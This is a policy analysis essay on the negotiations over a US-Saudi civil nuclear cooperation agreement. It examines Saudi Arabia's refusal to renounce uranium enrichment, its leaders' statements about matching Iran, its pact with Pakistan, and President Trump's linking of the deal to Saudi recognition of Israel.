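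Leverage also fails to explain the Saudi refusal. In 2012 Hibbs thought that the kingdom "might be a different story" because it had not yet chosen its suppliers, was considering American companies, and depended on the United States for protection against Iran. He suggested that it might accommodate Washington for the sake of the defence relationship. The reasoning was sensible, but military dependence on the United States was not enough to make the kingdom renounce enrichment.

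What a government wanted beforehand explains more. The UAE and Taiwan gave up something their policies already excluded, while the governments that refused wanted to keep the option, even if, like Vietnam, they had no plans to use it. This reasoning could be circular, since a refusal is itself evidence of what a government wants. The UAE's 2008 announcement helps here because it came before negotiations on the agreement were complete. Even so, six cases are too few to establish a rule.

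Riyadh can also fairly complain that the United States held it to a stricter standard than Vietnam. Washington accepted a non-binding statement of intent from Vietnam, and Congress made no serious attempt to block that agreement. Saudi Arabia had offered much the same in its 2008 memorandum. According to Einhorn, American negotiators insisted on a binding ban in the Middle East because they considered the danger of proliferation greater there. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two countries differently.

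### Sixteen years of talks

In the spring of 2008 Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in nearly the same position. The United States signed similar memoranda with both, and with Bahrain and Jordan. The Saudi memorandum included the statement of intent on fuel and an American offer to help develop nuclear energy for medicine, industry and electricity. A year later the UAE made its declaration binding, but Saudi Arabia never did.

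The Obama administration began seeking a 123 agreement with the kingdom in 2012, and negotiators discussed a draft text. Washington asked for a binding commitment not to enrich or reprocess, but the Saudis would not give up what they considered a sovereign right, and the talks stalled. The Saudis had offered assurances that their programme was peaceful, and their atomic energy officials had argued that a fleet of 16 or more reactors justified a domestic enrichment plant far better than the UAE's four did.

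The first Trump administration had a stronger commercial interest in a deal. Rick Perry, the energy secretary, hoped reactor sales to Saudi Arabia would help revive the American nuclear industry, and visited Riyadh in December 2017 to restart negotiations. That month the Saudi energy minister, Khalid al-Falih, told Reuters that "we will not deprive ourselves of accessing our natural resources and localizing an industry", which Einhorn took as a reference to enrichment.

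Formal negotiations resumed in 2018 under a new American administration that was eager to sell reactors. Washington again pressed for the gold standard, and the Saudis again refused, according to Brookings. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the two governments had "not made significant progress". The auditors attributed this to persistent differences over the Additional Protocol, enrichment and reprocessing, the Congressional Research Service reports.

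In 2022, under President Biden, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a modest memorandum on nuclear safety and the exchange of technical information. In 2023 they began closely held talks on civil nuclear cooperation as part of a larger package that would include Saudi recognition of Israel. Saudi Arabia now reportedly wanted the United States to build an enrichment plant in the kingdom.

Accounts differ on what Washington was prepared to accept:

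| Source | The Biden-era talks |
|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | The old differences reportedly persisted. In September 2023 unnamed American and Israeli officials told the press that Washington was considering an American-run enrichment operation in the kingdom. |
| Brookings | The two sides reportedly made significant headway on the outlines of a deal. For Washington the transfer of enrichment technology was a red line. |
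| FDD | The administration explored concepts for an American-operated plant. |
| Menton | The administration looked for ways around the Saudi refusal that would preserve long-standing American priorities, including nonproliferation. |

The FDD entry comes from *Washington Must Not Relax Nonproliferation Standards for Saudi Arabia* (2026), a brief that opposes the later agreement. The four accounts disagree mainly about how far the talks had got. An American-run plant would have been compatible with the red line if Saudis never learned how the centrifuges worked. But "considering" or "exploring" a plant does not mean offering one, and the most specific claim comes from unnamed officials. None of the four accounts describes a Saudi promise to renounce enrichment.

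The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 interrupted the diplomacy. In 2024 both governments wanted to continue, but they had not signed a nuclear cooperation agreement by the end of the year.

Over those years the Saudi request had grown from asking Washington not to forbid enrichment, under Obama and in Trump's first term, to asking it to build the enrichment plant by 2023. Washington had meanwhile moved from demanding a permanent ban to discussing enrichment on Saudi soil. Holding out seems to have improved the terms on offer, but it may not have been the only reason. The Biden administration badly wanted Saudi Arabia to recognize Israel, and the nuclear talks had not been tied to recognition in earlier rounds.

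### What Congress did

Many members of Congress wanted stricter terms than the law required. In 2011 House members introduced legislation to make every partner forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but it did not become law. While the first Trump administration was negotiating with Saudi Arabia, Republican Senator Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, and Democratic Senator Edward Markey joined House members in introducing a bill to change the voting rules so that a Saudi agreement could take effect only if both chambers voted for it.

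The Rubio-Markey bill would have shifted the burden from the agreement's opponents to its supporters. Under the ordinary procedure, opponents need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto if everyone votes. The bill would have let 51 senators or 218 representatives stop the agreement by voting no, so Saudi negotiators would have had to satisfy a majority in each chamber as well as the president. Brookings notes that the bill did not become law.

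Congress did enact a weaker measure, Section 1264 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, which delays agreements with countries that lack the Additional Protocol until 90 days after the president sends Congress the required report. Kerr and Nikitin add that the section exempts countries whose agreements were already in force in June 2019, so it affects newcomers such as Saudi Arabia.

Congress doesn't have to accept the report or vote on it, so Section 1264 gave legislators a warning and some time, but no veto. The section did not mention enrichment. From fiscal year 2020 through fiscal year 2025, Congress also restricted the use of Export-Import Bank funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom met nonproliferation conditions. That could make an American reactor more expensive to finance, but Saudi Arabia could afford the extra expense.

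In 2012, Hibbs expected that legislators concerned about Israel's security would almost certainly forbid cooperation if Riyadh did not rule out enrichment. If Saudi officials ever believed this, they did not change their position. The laws Congress passed gave them little reason to, since a president who wanted an agreement without the gold standard needed the support of only a little over a third of one chamber.

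### Einhorn's 15-year moratorium

In January 2018, as the Trump administration prepared to reopen the talks, Einhorn proposed a compromise in which Saudi Arabia would make a binding promise not to enrich or reprocess for the first 15 years of the agreement. From the tenth year, a joint commission would examine how much fuel the kingdom needed and how best to obtain it. The commission would consider how many reactors the Saudis had built, whether the international fuel market was reliable, and what other countries in the region were doing.

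After 15 years the ban would end, and Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium if Washington approved each case. The agreement would last only 20 or 25 years. If the Americans kept refusing without good reason, the Saudis could let it expire and then enrich any uranium that had no American connection. Einhorn suggested adding the Additional Protocol and the removal of spent fuel from Saudi Arabia.

He offered this because he thought the alternative to a compromise was no agreement. Without an agreement, he argued, Washington would lose its view of the Saudi programme and its chance to influence it. He estimated that Saudi Arabia would have no practical need for enrichment for at least 20 to 25 years. The drawbacks were that the UAE could invoke its equal-terms clause and that Saudis who wanted to match Iran soon would be dissatisfied.

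The proposal's weakest point is what happens after year 15. The Americans could see the commission as a way to keep refusing enrichment, while the Saudis could see it as a way to get enrichment approved. Einhorn's short expiry date settles that disagreement in Riyadh's favour, because a patient government could wait for the ban to end. But 15 years is a long time for a programme that has yet to build a power reactor, and a ban signed in 2018 would have lasted until 2033.

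Offering the moratorium would also have tested whether Riyadh objected only to a permanent ban. The Congressional Research Service's history of the talks records no such American offer. The record up to 2024 therefore shows that Saudi Arabia rejected a permanent ban, but not whether it would have accepted a temporary one.

### Would Russia or China have supplied it?

People who favour softer terms often argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China. FDD reports that the second Trump administration hinted at this argument when defending its approach. The argument is strong for reactors. Companies from four other countries have bid to build them, and Einhorn expected none of their governments to demand the gold standard. He thought Russia and China might not even require the kingdom to ask permission before enriching uranium they had supplied.

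But permission to enrich is of little use without centrifuges, and the argument is much weaker on how Saudi Arabia would get them. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 2011 guideline makes the Additional Protocol, or a comparable substitute, a condition of supplying enrichment technology. By refusing the Protocol, Saudi Arabia made it harder to get centrifuges from the suppliers it was supposed to turn to.

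The guideline is not binding, so the suppliers' conduct is better evidence. Brookings wrote in 2024 that it knew of no transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it since the black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan collapsed about 20 years earlier. The last such government-approved transfer to a state without nuclear weapons was much older. Menton finds that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in providing enrichment to its customers.

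China and Russia also have their own reasons not to help Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. In May 2018 Einhorn judged that China was highly unlikely to help while it was trying to improve relations with Iran. Russia sells reactor fuel, and he noted that it did not want Iran to make its own for the Russian reactors there. The same commercial interest would apply to a Russian reactor in Saudi Arabia.

This restraint might not last, because Russia and China held back while the United States was also refusing and pressing other suppliers to refuse. If the United States built an enrichment plant for the kingdom, Brookings asked, how could it persuade Russia and China not to offer one to win a reactor contract? An American plant meant to keep them out could therefore prompt them to offer enrichment too.

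Riyadh also had years to try other suppliers. It first asked foreign companies for information about reactors in 2017, and Russian and Chinese state companies later bid. By the end of 2024 it had not ordered a power reactor, and no enrichment deal with Russia or China had come to light. The kingdom may have been waiting for better American terms, or it may not have been in a hurry to build reactors. Either way, the threat to go elsewhere was more useful to Saudi Arabia as a bargaining position than as a way to obtain centrifuges.

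## Matching Iran

Since 2011 Saudi princes and ministers have repeatedly tied the kingdom's nuclear choices to Iran's. Any prediction depends partly on how seriously we take these statements. A government that wants a technology because its rival has it may give it up if the rival does, but one that wants it for its own reasons probably won't.

### What Saudi leaders have said

Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief and ambassador to Washington, made the early statements. In mid-2011 he warned senior NATO officials that an Iranian bomb would push the kingdom into policies with "untold and possibly dramatic consequences". Burke's *Riyadh will build nuclear weapons if Iran gets them, Saudi prince warns* reports that he did not say what those policies were.

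That December he was more explicit. He told a conference in Riyadh that if the world failed to disarm Israel and to keep Iran from the bomb, the kingdom must "look into all options we are given, including obtaining these weapons ourselves", according to Arabian Business. The Jerusalem Post, citing the news agency AFP, reported him as saying that those efforts had already failed. In both versions he named Israel as well as Iran, and spoke of considering nuclear weapons rather than building them.

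In March 2015 six world powers were close to a deal that would let Iran keep a limited enrichment programme. "Whatever comes out of these talks, we will want the same," Turki told the BBC. City AM's *Iran nuclear programme* reported him as adding that if Iran could enrich uranium "to whatever level", Saudi Arabia would not be the only country to ask for that. Gulf News' *Saudi prince warns Iran deal risks nuclear proliferation* noted that he no longer held any government post.

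Three years later, in a March 2018 interview with CBS, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the threat himself. CBS News' *Saudi crown prince warns of nuclear arms race* called it the first American television interview with a Saudi leader since 2005. Asked whether Saudi Arabia needed nuclear weapons to counter Iran, he said the kingdom did not want a nuclear bomb, but "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible" (Arab News' *If Iran gets nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia will follow suit*, 2018). Ahram Online's *Saudi Crown Prince talks to CBS about Iran, humanitarian crisis in Yemen* reported that he also dismissed Iran as "not a rival", with a smaller economy and a weaker army than several Muslim countries.

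On 9 May 2018, the day after President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, CNN asked Saudi Arabia's foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, what the kingdom would do if Iran restarted its nuclear programme. He said that if Iran got "a nuclear capability", the kingdom would do "everything we can" to get one too. Asked whether he meant that the kingdom would work to acquire its own capability, he replied, "That's what we mean." When asked that day whether Saudi Arabia would have American support, the White House press secretary said she did not know of "a specific policy announcement on that front". Arms Control Association's *White House Should State Opposition to Saudi Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2018) called the White House's reply an invitation to mischief.

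Al-Jubeir's later successor, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, was vaguer. "If Iran gets an operational nuclear weapon, all bets are off," he told a conference in Abu Dhabi on 11 December 2022. He predicted that states in the region would look for ways to "ensure their own security", according to Reuters' *Saudi foreign minister* (2022), but he did not say that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb.

In September 2023 the crown prince raised the subject again, on Fox News, saying, "If they get one, we have to get one." He gave security and the balance of power in the Middle East as reasons, but added, "we don't want to see that". The Hill's *Saudi crown prince on Iran acquiring nuclear weapons* also reported that he thought it a bad move for any country to seek nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reported that Faisal bin Farhan urged the UN General Assembly that month to work for "a world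 free of nuclear weapons, especially in the Middle East".

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have produced a new threat of this kind. In February 2026, *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* (Gambrell, 2026) still relied on the crown prince's earlier statement. In March, Iran attacked a Saudi oil refinery on the Red Sea with a drone. Faisal bin Farhan said the kingdom reserved the right to respond militarily, but his remarks quoted in *Saudi Arabia issues stark warning to Iran* (Isaac) do not mention nuclear weapons.

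### A bomb for a bomb, or a plant for a plant

People who write about the Saudi position often conflate two claims: that the kingdom will get a nuclear weapon if Iran has one, and that it will enrich uranium if Iran does.

| Date | Speaker | If Iran ... | Saudi Arabia ... | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Turki al-Faisal, out of office | gets nuclear weapons, and Israel keeps its own | must consider getting them | Weapon, weakly |
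| March 2015 | Turki al-Faisal, out of office | may enrich uranium under a deal | will want the same | Enrichment |
| March 2018 | Mohammed bin Salman | develops a bomb | will follow suit as soon as possible | Weapon |
| May 2018 | Adel al-Jubeir | acquires "a nuclear capability" | will do everything it can to do the same | Weapon, probably |
| December 2022 | Faisal bin Farhan | gets an operational weapon | is no longer bound by "all bets" | Weapon, weakly |
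| September 2023 | Mohammed bin Salman | gets a weapon | has to get one | Weapon |

The enrichment claim depends almost entirely on Turki's 2015 interview. A senior prince may say what the government thinks, but he can't commit it to a policy. Al-Jubeir's word "capability" could cover enrichment, but in May 2018 Iran was already enriching uranium within the limits of the 2015 deal, so his condition would already have been met. Squassoni writes that Saudi officials have insisted since 2011 that they will acquire whatever capabilities Iran has, a broader promise than serving leaders made in these statements.

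The two claims also have different legal consequences. The NPT lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium under safeguards, whatever Iran does. Building a bomb would break the treaty unless the kingdom withdrew first. Ministers who announce plans to enrich therefore don't need to mention Iran, and they usually talk about ore and exports.

The crown prince's 2018 threat to build a weapon gives the kingdom a reason to want an enrichment plant. A country without its own source of weapons material can't follow suit "as soon as possible" unless somebody gives it the material or a finished bomb. If he meant the threat, he had a use for enrichment even if Iran stopped at reactor fuel.

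A wish to match Iran might also explain why Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol, which the economic case for enrichment does not. Squassoni suggests that Riyadh may resent having to accept the Protocol when Iran has none in force. The dates only partly support her, because Iran was applying the Protocol when Saudi Arabia refused it during the first Trump administration. If Riyadh had wanted only equal treatment, it could have accepted the Protocol then and suspended it when Iran did in 2021.

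### The argument for hedging

Analysts say a country is hedging when it acquires the means to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but puts off deciding whether to build them. They call the capacity itself nuclear latency. Ifri (2025), the French institute of international relations, attributes Saudi Arabia's temptation to hedge to regional insecurity, doubts about American guarantees and a fragile détente with Iran. Hedging explains the Saudi demand only if an enrichment plant would shorten the path to a bomb and the threat to build a bomb would be useful against Iran, Washington or both.

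An enrichment plant would considerably shorten the path to a nuclear weapon, since enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about two thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade. The Arms Control Association says that the ballistic missiles Saudi Arabia bought from China could technically carry a nuclear warhead, and cites media reports that the kingdom is now making missiles with Chinese help. But Saudi Arabia would still have to master the design of a weapon, including the synchronised explosives that set it off. Ifri judges that the country lacks the technical capacity to develop nuclear weapons quickly.

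A plant run only by Americans would be a much weaker hedge than one the Saudis had built themselves. The kingdom could seize it in a crisis, as Squassoni and the Arms Control Association warn, but might then have nobody who knew how to run or repair the centrifuges.

The threat could plausibly deter Iran. Iran would gain less from a bomb if its neighbour soon had one too, and its leaders can weigh that before deciding. Bilal Saab, in Al Majalla's *Key takeaways from Mohammed bin Salman’s Fox interview* (2023), thought the crown prince spoke so openly because he hoped to deter Iran, or at least to make clear that it would face a nuclear-armed Saudi Arabia. Saab called this a normal reaction between rivals, like Pakistan's response to India's bomb.

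There is little sign that the Saudi threat works. After Washington announced the Saudi agreement in July 2026, an Iranian interior ministry spokesman, Ali Zeinivand, said that Iran would have "more freedom of action than anyone else" in an arms race (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*). A spokesman's boast is weak evidence of how Iran's leaders would decide. But other influences on them are much larger than the Saudi threat, such as American and Israeli air strikes and the wishes of Iran's partners. In November 2026 Iran said that China and Russia opposed a change in its nuclear doctrine (Arab News, 2026, *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine*).

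Saudi Arabia could also use hedging to win concessions from Washington. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe examines how countries use the possibility of a bomb to bargain with much stronger states. The stronger state must believe that the country will build a bomb if refused and will stop if it gets what it wants. A country with too little nuclear technology can't make the threat believable, while one with too much has trouble convincing others that it will stop. Volpe finds that the best bargaining position is in between, around the point where a country is becoming able to produce its own weapons material.

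Saudi Arabia has not reached that point, so on Volpe's account its threat should have won it little. His theory explains much better why Riyadh might want an enrichment plant, which would bring the kingdom into the range where such threats begin to work. The Arms Control Association wants Congress to ask whether the Saudis, once enrichment is under way in the kingdom, would threaten to build a bomb to extract further American security guarantees.

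Washington did soften its terms, but latency may not be the reason. Gavito (2026), in *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, sees the agreement as part of an effort to shore up Gulf allies whose security and economies had suffered in the Iran war. American forces also needed Saudi cooperation. In May 2026 the crown prince refused to let them use Saudi airspace to escort merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Atomjuk lehet a szaúdiaknak, de nem mindenki boldog* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet that draws partly on Reuters. If that second-hand account is right, control of its airspace gave Riyadh more bargaining power in the short run than a bomb it could not yet build.

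The crown prince may have made the threats to get better terms, but they also gave Congress its best argument for refusing those terms. Opponents of nuclear cooperation have quoted the threats against Saudi Arabia since 2018, and Squassoni argues that no agreement should go ahead until the kingdom commits itself to peaceful use regardless of what Iran does.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, disputes the assumption that an Iranian bomb would lead to a Saudi one. It notes that countries have rarely built nuclear weapons because a rival did, and have more often held back, hedged or found other ways to deter. The record supports this. President Kennedy thought there could be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, but more than 60 years later there are nine. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation*, however, attributes much of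 that restraint to the United States, which used diplomacy, sabotage and force to stop new programmes. The past may therefore be a poor guide if Washington starts helping its partners to enrich. And since the Stimson Center counts hedging among the common responses, it could accept that the kingdom is hedging while doubting that it would carry out its threat to build a bomb.

### The pact with Pakistan

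In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has about 170 nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. Gambrell reports that Pakistan's defence minister then said his country's nuclear programme "will be made available" to the kingdom if needed. The pact followed an Israeli attack on Hamas officials in Qatar, and many observers took the minister's remark as a warning to Israel rather than to Iran.

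One can read the pact as a substitute for a Saudi bomb. If Pakistan would defend the kingdom with nuclear weapons, Riyadh has less reason to build its own or to want enrichment as a hedge. Germany and Japan have lived without nuclear weapons under American protection for decades. Pakistan's protection would also let Riyadh match an Iranian bomb at once, while a Saudi enrichment programme would take years.

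Dumbacher, in *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, takes the pact as a sign of the opposite. She sees a government collecting several hedges at once, including Pakistani protection and an enrichment option. The order of events fits her reading somewhat better, because Riyadh still wanted the option ten months after signing the pact. Saudi leaders may also distrust the protection, because a minister's remark is not a guarantee and Pakistan would be risking its own cities to defend Saudi ones. The pact did not stop Iran from attacking the Saudi refinery in March 2026, although no one expects a nuclear umbrella to stop every drone.

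None of this proves that the kingdom wants a bomb, because a government that wanted enrichment only to sell fuel would also have kept asking for it after signing a defence pact. The pact does show that Saudi leaders were looking for protection beyond the United States and were not thinking only of Iran.

### The Iran war as a test

If Saudi Arabia wanted enrichment mainly because Iran had it, its demand should have weakened when Iran lost much of its capacity to enrich. Recent events provide a near-test of this. In January 2025, when Iran was enriching on a large scale, the Saudi energy minister said that the kingdom would enrich uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they began a war meant to destroy its nuclear programme. In July 2026 Riyadh signed an agreement that left open the possibility of Saudi enrichment.

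The demand therefore did not depend on Iran having working enrichment plants. In the 2008 memorandum, the Saudis said they intended to buy their fuel abroad, even though Iran was already running centrifuges. Simply copying Iran does not explain the Saudi position in either 2008 or 2026.

A looser version of the claim still holds, because the attacks did not return Iran to where it was before it learned to enrich. The Atlantic Council expects Iran to keep its nuclear ambitions, its expertise and perhaps some of its capabilities after the war. In a memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026, Iran agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", which falls well short of dismantling it. Verfassungsblog (2026) described the state of Iran's nuclear capabilities that July as opaque.

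Before the war, Iran had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the formula for separative work, and with the same tails as before, producing such material takes more than 97 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Any of it that survived could be enriched the rest of the way in a small, hidden plant. The Arms Control Association expects inspectors to have trouble accounting for the material after the strikes. Saudi leaders may not see an Iran with fewer centrifuges and a missing stockpile as much safer than the Iran of 2024.

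The war also made Iran more dangerous to its neighbours. Iranian missiles and drones struck homes, oil facilities, airports and desalination plants in the region, according to a joint statement by 12 Arab and Muslim foreign ministers. The Atlantic Council expects the leaders of the countries Iran attacked to look for a way to deter a future nuclear-armed Iran, and thinks many will conclude that they need nuclear weapons themselves. Salem and colleagues add that the war raised the possibility that Iran would change its doctrine and build a bomb. The war therefore left less of an Iranian nuclear programme for the Saudis to match but gave them new reasons to fear Iran, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

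Timing also makes the test harder to interpret. The agreement is meant to last 30 years, and a government planning that far ahead would not drop an option because its rival had been set back a few years. Few governments give up a concession because one of their original reasons for seeking it has weakened. The compromise under discussion in 2023 could already have made Saudi Arabia the second country in the Middle East, after Iran, to enrich uranium openly, according to a Carnegie Endowment news digest.

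The war thus counts against the strict form of the enrichment claim. But it does not show whether Saudi Arabia is hedging against Iran over the long term or wants a fuel industry or equal status, since all of these motives would have outlasted the strikes. Nor does the war test the weapons claim, because Iran has not built a bomb.

### How Washington assessed the threats

The administration's unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement on the Saudi agreement, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, acknowledges that the crown prince made "concerning public statements" that the kingdom would quickly follow Iran in developing a nuclear weapon. It also says that Saudi Arabia has "repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment" to peaceful nuclear energy and the NPT, and that the agreement "contains strong nonproliferation terms".

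The Arms Control Association objects that the administration gives no good reason to believe the pledges over the threats, and does not adequately explain why the kingdom refuses the Additional Protocol. Even if the pledges are sincere, they don't rebut the threats, because a government can honour the NPT while Iran has no bomb and still intend to abandon it if Iran gets one.

The administration also sent Congress a classified assessment, which may deal with this more fully. *Saudi Arabia has kept nuclear weapons option open* (Press TV, September 2026) relayed a report that American intelligence had concluded in classified assessments that Riyadh had not ruled out a weapons programme. The Iranian state owns Press TV and has an obvious interest in the story. Even if the report is accurate, it adds little to what the crown prince said on television.

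FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) criticises the assessment for also failing to explain how the administration would restrain Iranian enrichment after authorising enrichment in a rival country. Trump has suggested he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, while the joint study that could lead to a Saudi plant is due to take two years. Iranian negotiators can now demand to be treated like Saudi Arabia. Iran has long refused restrictions that do not apply to other countries without nuclear weapons, and Zeinivand has already accused the United States of discrimination.

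## The link to recognition of Israel

In 2023 the nuclear talks became part of a larger negotiation about Israel. Scholars use the term issue linkage for making agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another. Linkage can produce a bargain that neither matter would produce alone, because each side can give up something it values less than the other side does. The United States badly wanted Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel, a step diplomats call normalisation, and Saudi Arabia wanted American protection, weapons and nuclear technology.

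In 2023 and 2024 Saudi Arabia asked the United States for nuclear cooperation and a defence pact in return for recognising Israel. On 23 July 2026 President Trump instead made recognition of Israel a condition of a nuclear agreement that the two governments had already signed.

This history is evidence about why Saudi Arabia wanted enrichment. If it asked for enrichment mainly to trade it for something better, a good enough offer might also persuade it to promise to give up other technologies.

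### The package of 2023 and 2024

In 2020 the first Trump administration brokered the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco established relations with Israel. *Implications of a Security Pact with Saudi Arabia* (Pillar, 2024) points out that Washington made concessions to secure these agreements. The United States promised the UAE F-35 fighter jets and armed drones, and it recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara.

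Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman wanted more than the others had received. By March 2023 he was asking for a formal security guarantee, help with a civilian nuclear programme and fewer restrictions on American arms sales. President Biden, who had promised as a candidate to treat the Saudi government as a "pariah", was willing to negotiate. According to Al-Monitor (2026), diplomats thought in 2023 that Riyadh was close to recognising Israel. Pillar agrees that a deal may have been close by mid-year, but adds that growing violence in the occupied territories was already making it hard for any Arab ruler to offer Israel a friendly gesture.

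After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, Riyadh suspended the recognition process. The Biden administration still pursued Saudi recognition, but now hoped to use it as leverage to get Israel to moderate the war and take steps towards a Palestinian state. In 2024 Brookings listed three declared Saudi conditions for recognition: American security guarantees, a nuclear agreement and a pathway to Palestinian statehood. The administration wanted to settle all three by early summer, before the American election could interfere.

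The Palestinian condition dates back to at least 2002, when the Arab League offered Israel full relations in return for an end to the occupation and a Palestinian state. But the Saudi demands of March 2023, as Pillar lists them, were all things that Washington could supply. After the Gaza war began, Riyadh put much more weight on the Palestinian condition, which only Israel could meet.

Saudi Arabia's condition for recognising Israel is worded in different ways. Axios' *Saudi Arabia nuclear deal hinges on Israel pact, Trump says* (2026) quotes the Saudis as requiring an "irreversible and time-bound path" to a Palestinian state. A Congressional Research Service report of November 2026, which the Jewish news agency JTA summarises, finds that official Saudi statements require the state itself, with East Jerusalem as its capital. Israel could offer a path by making a commitment, but creating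 a state would take years. The looser wording therefore leaves the crown prince some room to recognise Israel before a Palestinian state exists, and he said in 2025 that the kingdom would like to join the Abraham Accords.

Israel has offered neither. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government opposes a Palestinian state, and Gadi Eisenkot, a leading opposition figure, has pledged that there will not be one under a government he forms. A change of government in Israel might therefore not be enough to satisfy Riyadh.

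### The separation of 2025

The two governments had begun to consider leaving Israel out of the deal before Biden left office. Just before the November 2024 election, Axios reported that his administration was making a last push for a smaller defence agreement without Saudi recognition of Israel. Jewish Insider's *Congress skeptical of lame-duck push for U.S. security deal with Saudi Arabia* (2024) found little enthusiasm for such an agreement among the legislators it asked. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who co-chaired a group in Congress that promotes the Abraham Accords, rejected it outright.

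The second Trump administration separated the nuclear talks from recognition of Israel. In May 2025, shortly before Trump visited the kingdom, Reuters reported that Washington no longer required normalisation for progress on civil nuclear cooperation. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, replied that he would "never support a defense agreement with Saudi Arabia" that left out normalisation, according to Israel National News' *Lindsey Graham*.

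His threat mattered more for a defence pact than for the nuclear agreement. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so a determined minority can block one. Recognition of Israel had been useful to the Biden administration partly because it would help win votes in Congress. A 123 agreement needed far fewer of those votes than a treaty because it takes effect unless Congress blocks it.

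Saudi Arabia had not recognised Israel when the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia & United States Sign Civil Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reports that the two governments declared their nuclear negotiations complete and signed a Strategic Defense Agreement. The visit also included the American sale of F-35s to the kingdom, according to Al-Monitor's *US, Saudi Arabia sign landmark nuclear power agreement* (2026).

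### Trump's condition

Trump approved the nuclear agreement in writing on 16 July 2026, and the governments announced the signing on 22 July. The next day he posted that the agreement was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining the very respected and successful Abraham Accords". The text of the agreement doesn't mention the accords, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

The White House denied that the demand was new. "If they don't join the Abraham Accords, the deal is off," said the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, adding that the president had told the Saudis so in many conversations (Kemp (2026), *Trump stuns Saudis by pinning nuclear deal to Israel ties*). She may be right about the conversations, but the American negotiators left the condition out of the text, which Trump approved a week before his post.

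Trump was asking Saudi Arabia for the same concession as Biden had, recognition of Israel, but was offering much less in return. In his post, he offered no defence treaty and no path to a Palestinian state. The kingdom had already received some of the Biden package in November 2025 without promising to recognise Israel, so Trump could hardly demand recognition in return for it afterwards.

Netanyahu responded within about an hour. He said Saudi membership would be a "historic leap forward for peace in the Middle East" and that the joint American and Israeli war on Iran had made a wider peace possible.

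The Saudi government made no official comment. Saudi media had been celebrating a "historic" agreement, but after the post they turned to other news, such as Trump's condemnation of attacks on Red Sea shipping. In *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, Leber and Menton (2026) called this a "resounding silence" and expected Saudi officials to wait for Trump to change his mind. Gavito reports that sources in Saudi Arabia rejected the link, saying the governments had finalised the agreement without it. According to an Arab Gulf States Institute article summarised by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Saudi officials still avoided a direct answer later in the year and talked about the formal steps and business opportunities for American companies.

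Riyadh probably had the least to lose by saying nothing, which left Trump free to back down from the condition. If it had accepted, it would have publicly abandoned its position on Palestine, and if it had refused, Trump might have felt obliged to cancel the agreement.

Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, predicted a week after the post that the Saudis would "call Trump's bluff" by waiting. She reasoned that holding back the agreement to pressure Riyadh would risk a review in the next Congress, which might be less friendly. She was right about the submission, which Trump made on 24 August with the text unchanged. But he had not dropped his demand. An official told The National that the president's position "has not changed" (*Trump submits Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, 2026).

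### Where Trump could still apply it

Trump can enforce his condition without changing the agreement. Once the congressional review ends, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters to bring the agreement into force, as JTA explains. The Atomic Energy Act sets no deadline for the president to send his. If Trump withheld the American letter until Riyadh recognised Israel, the agreement would be signed but not in force until then.

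That step was still open in early December. Senator Jeff Merkley, the Democrat leading the opposition to the agreement, said the governments had not yet exchanged several documents needed to put it into effect, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*.

Leavitt suggested in July that the governments could still write the condition into the agreement. That would be much harder, because Saudi Arabia would have to sign the amended text and Congress would have to review it. Trump could also withdraw the agreement from Congress before the review ends. President George W. Bush withdrew a nuclear agreement with Russia in 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia, and President Obama resubmitted it in 2010.

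A president would still have some leverage after the exchange of letters. American companies need export licences, and enriching uranium covered by the agreement requires a further written agreement between the governments. Washington could demand recognition of Israel at that point, in return for enrichment specifically. Squassoni suggests that Congress could also require normalisation before the agreement enters into force, which would be harder for Riyadh to wait out than a president's post.

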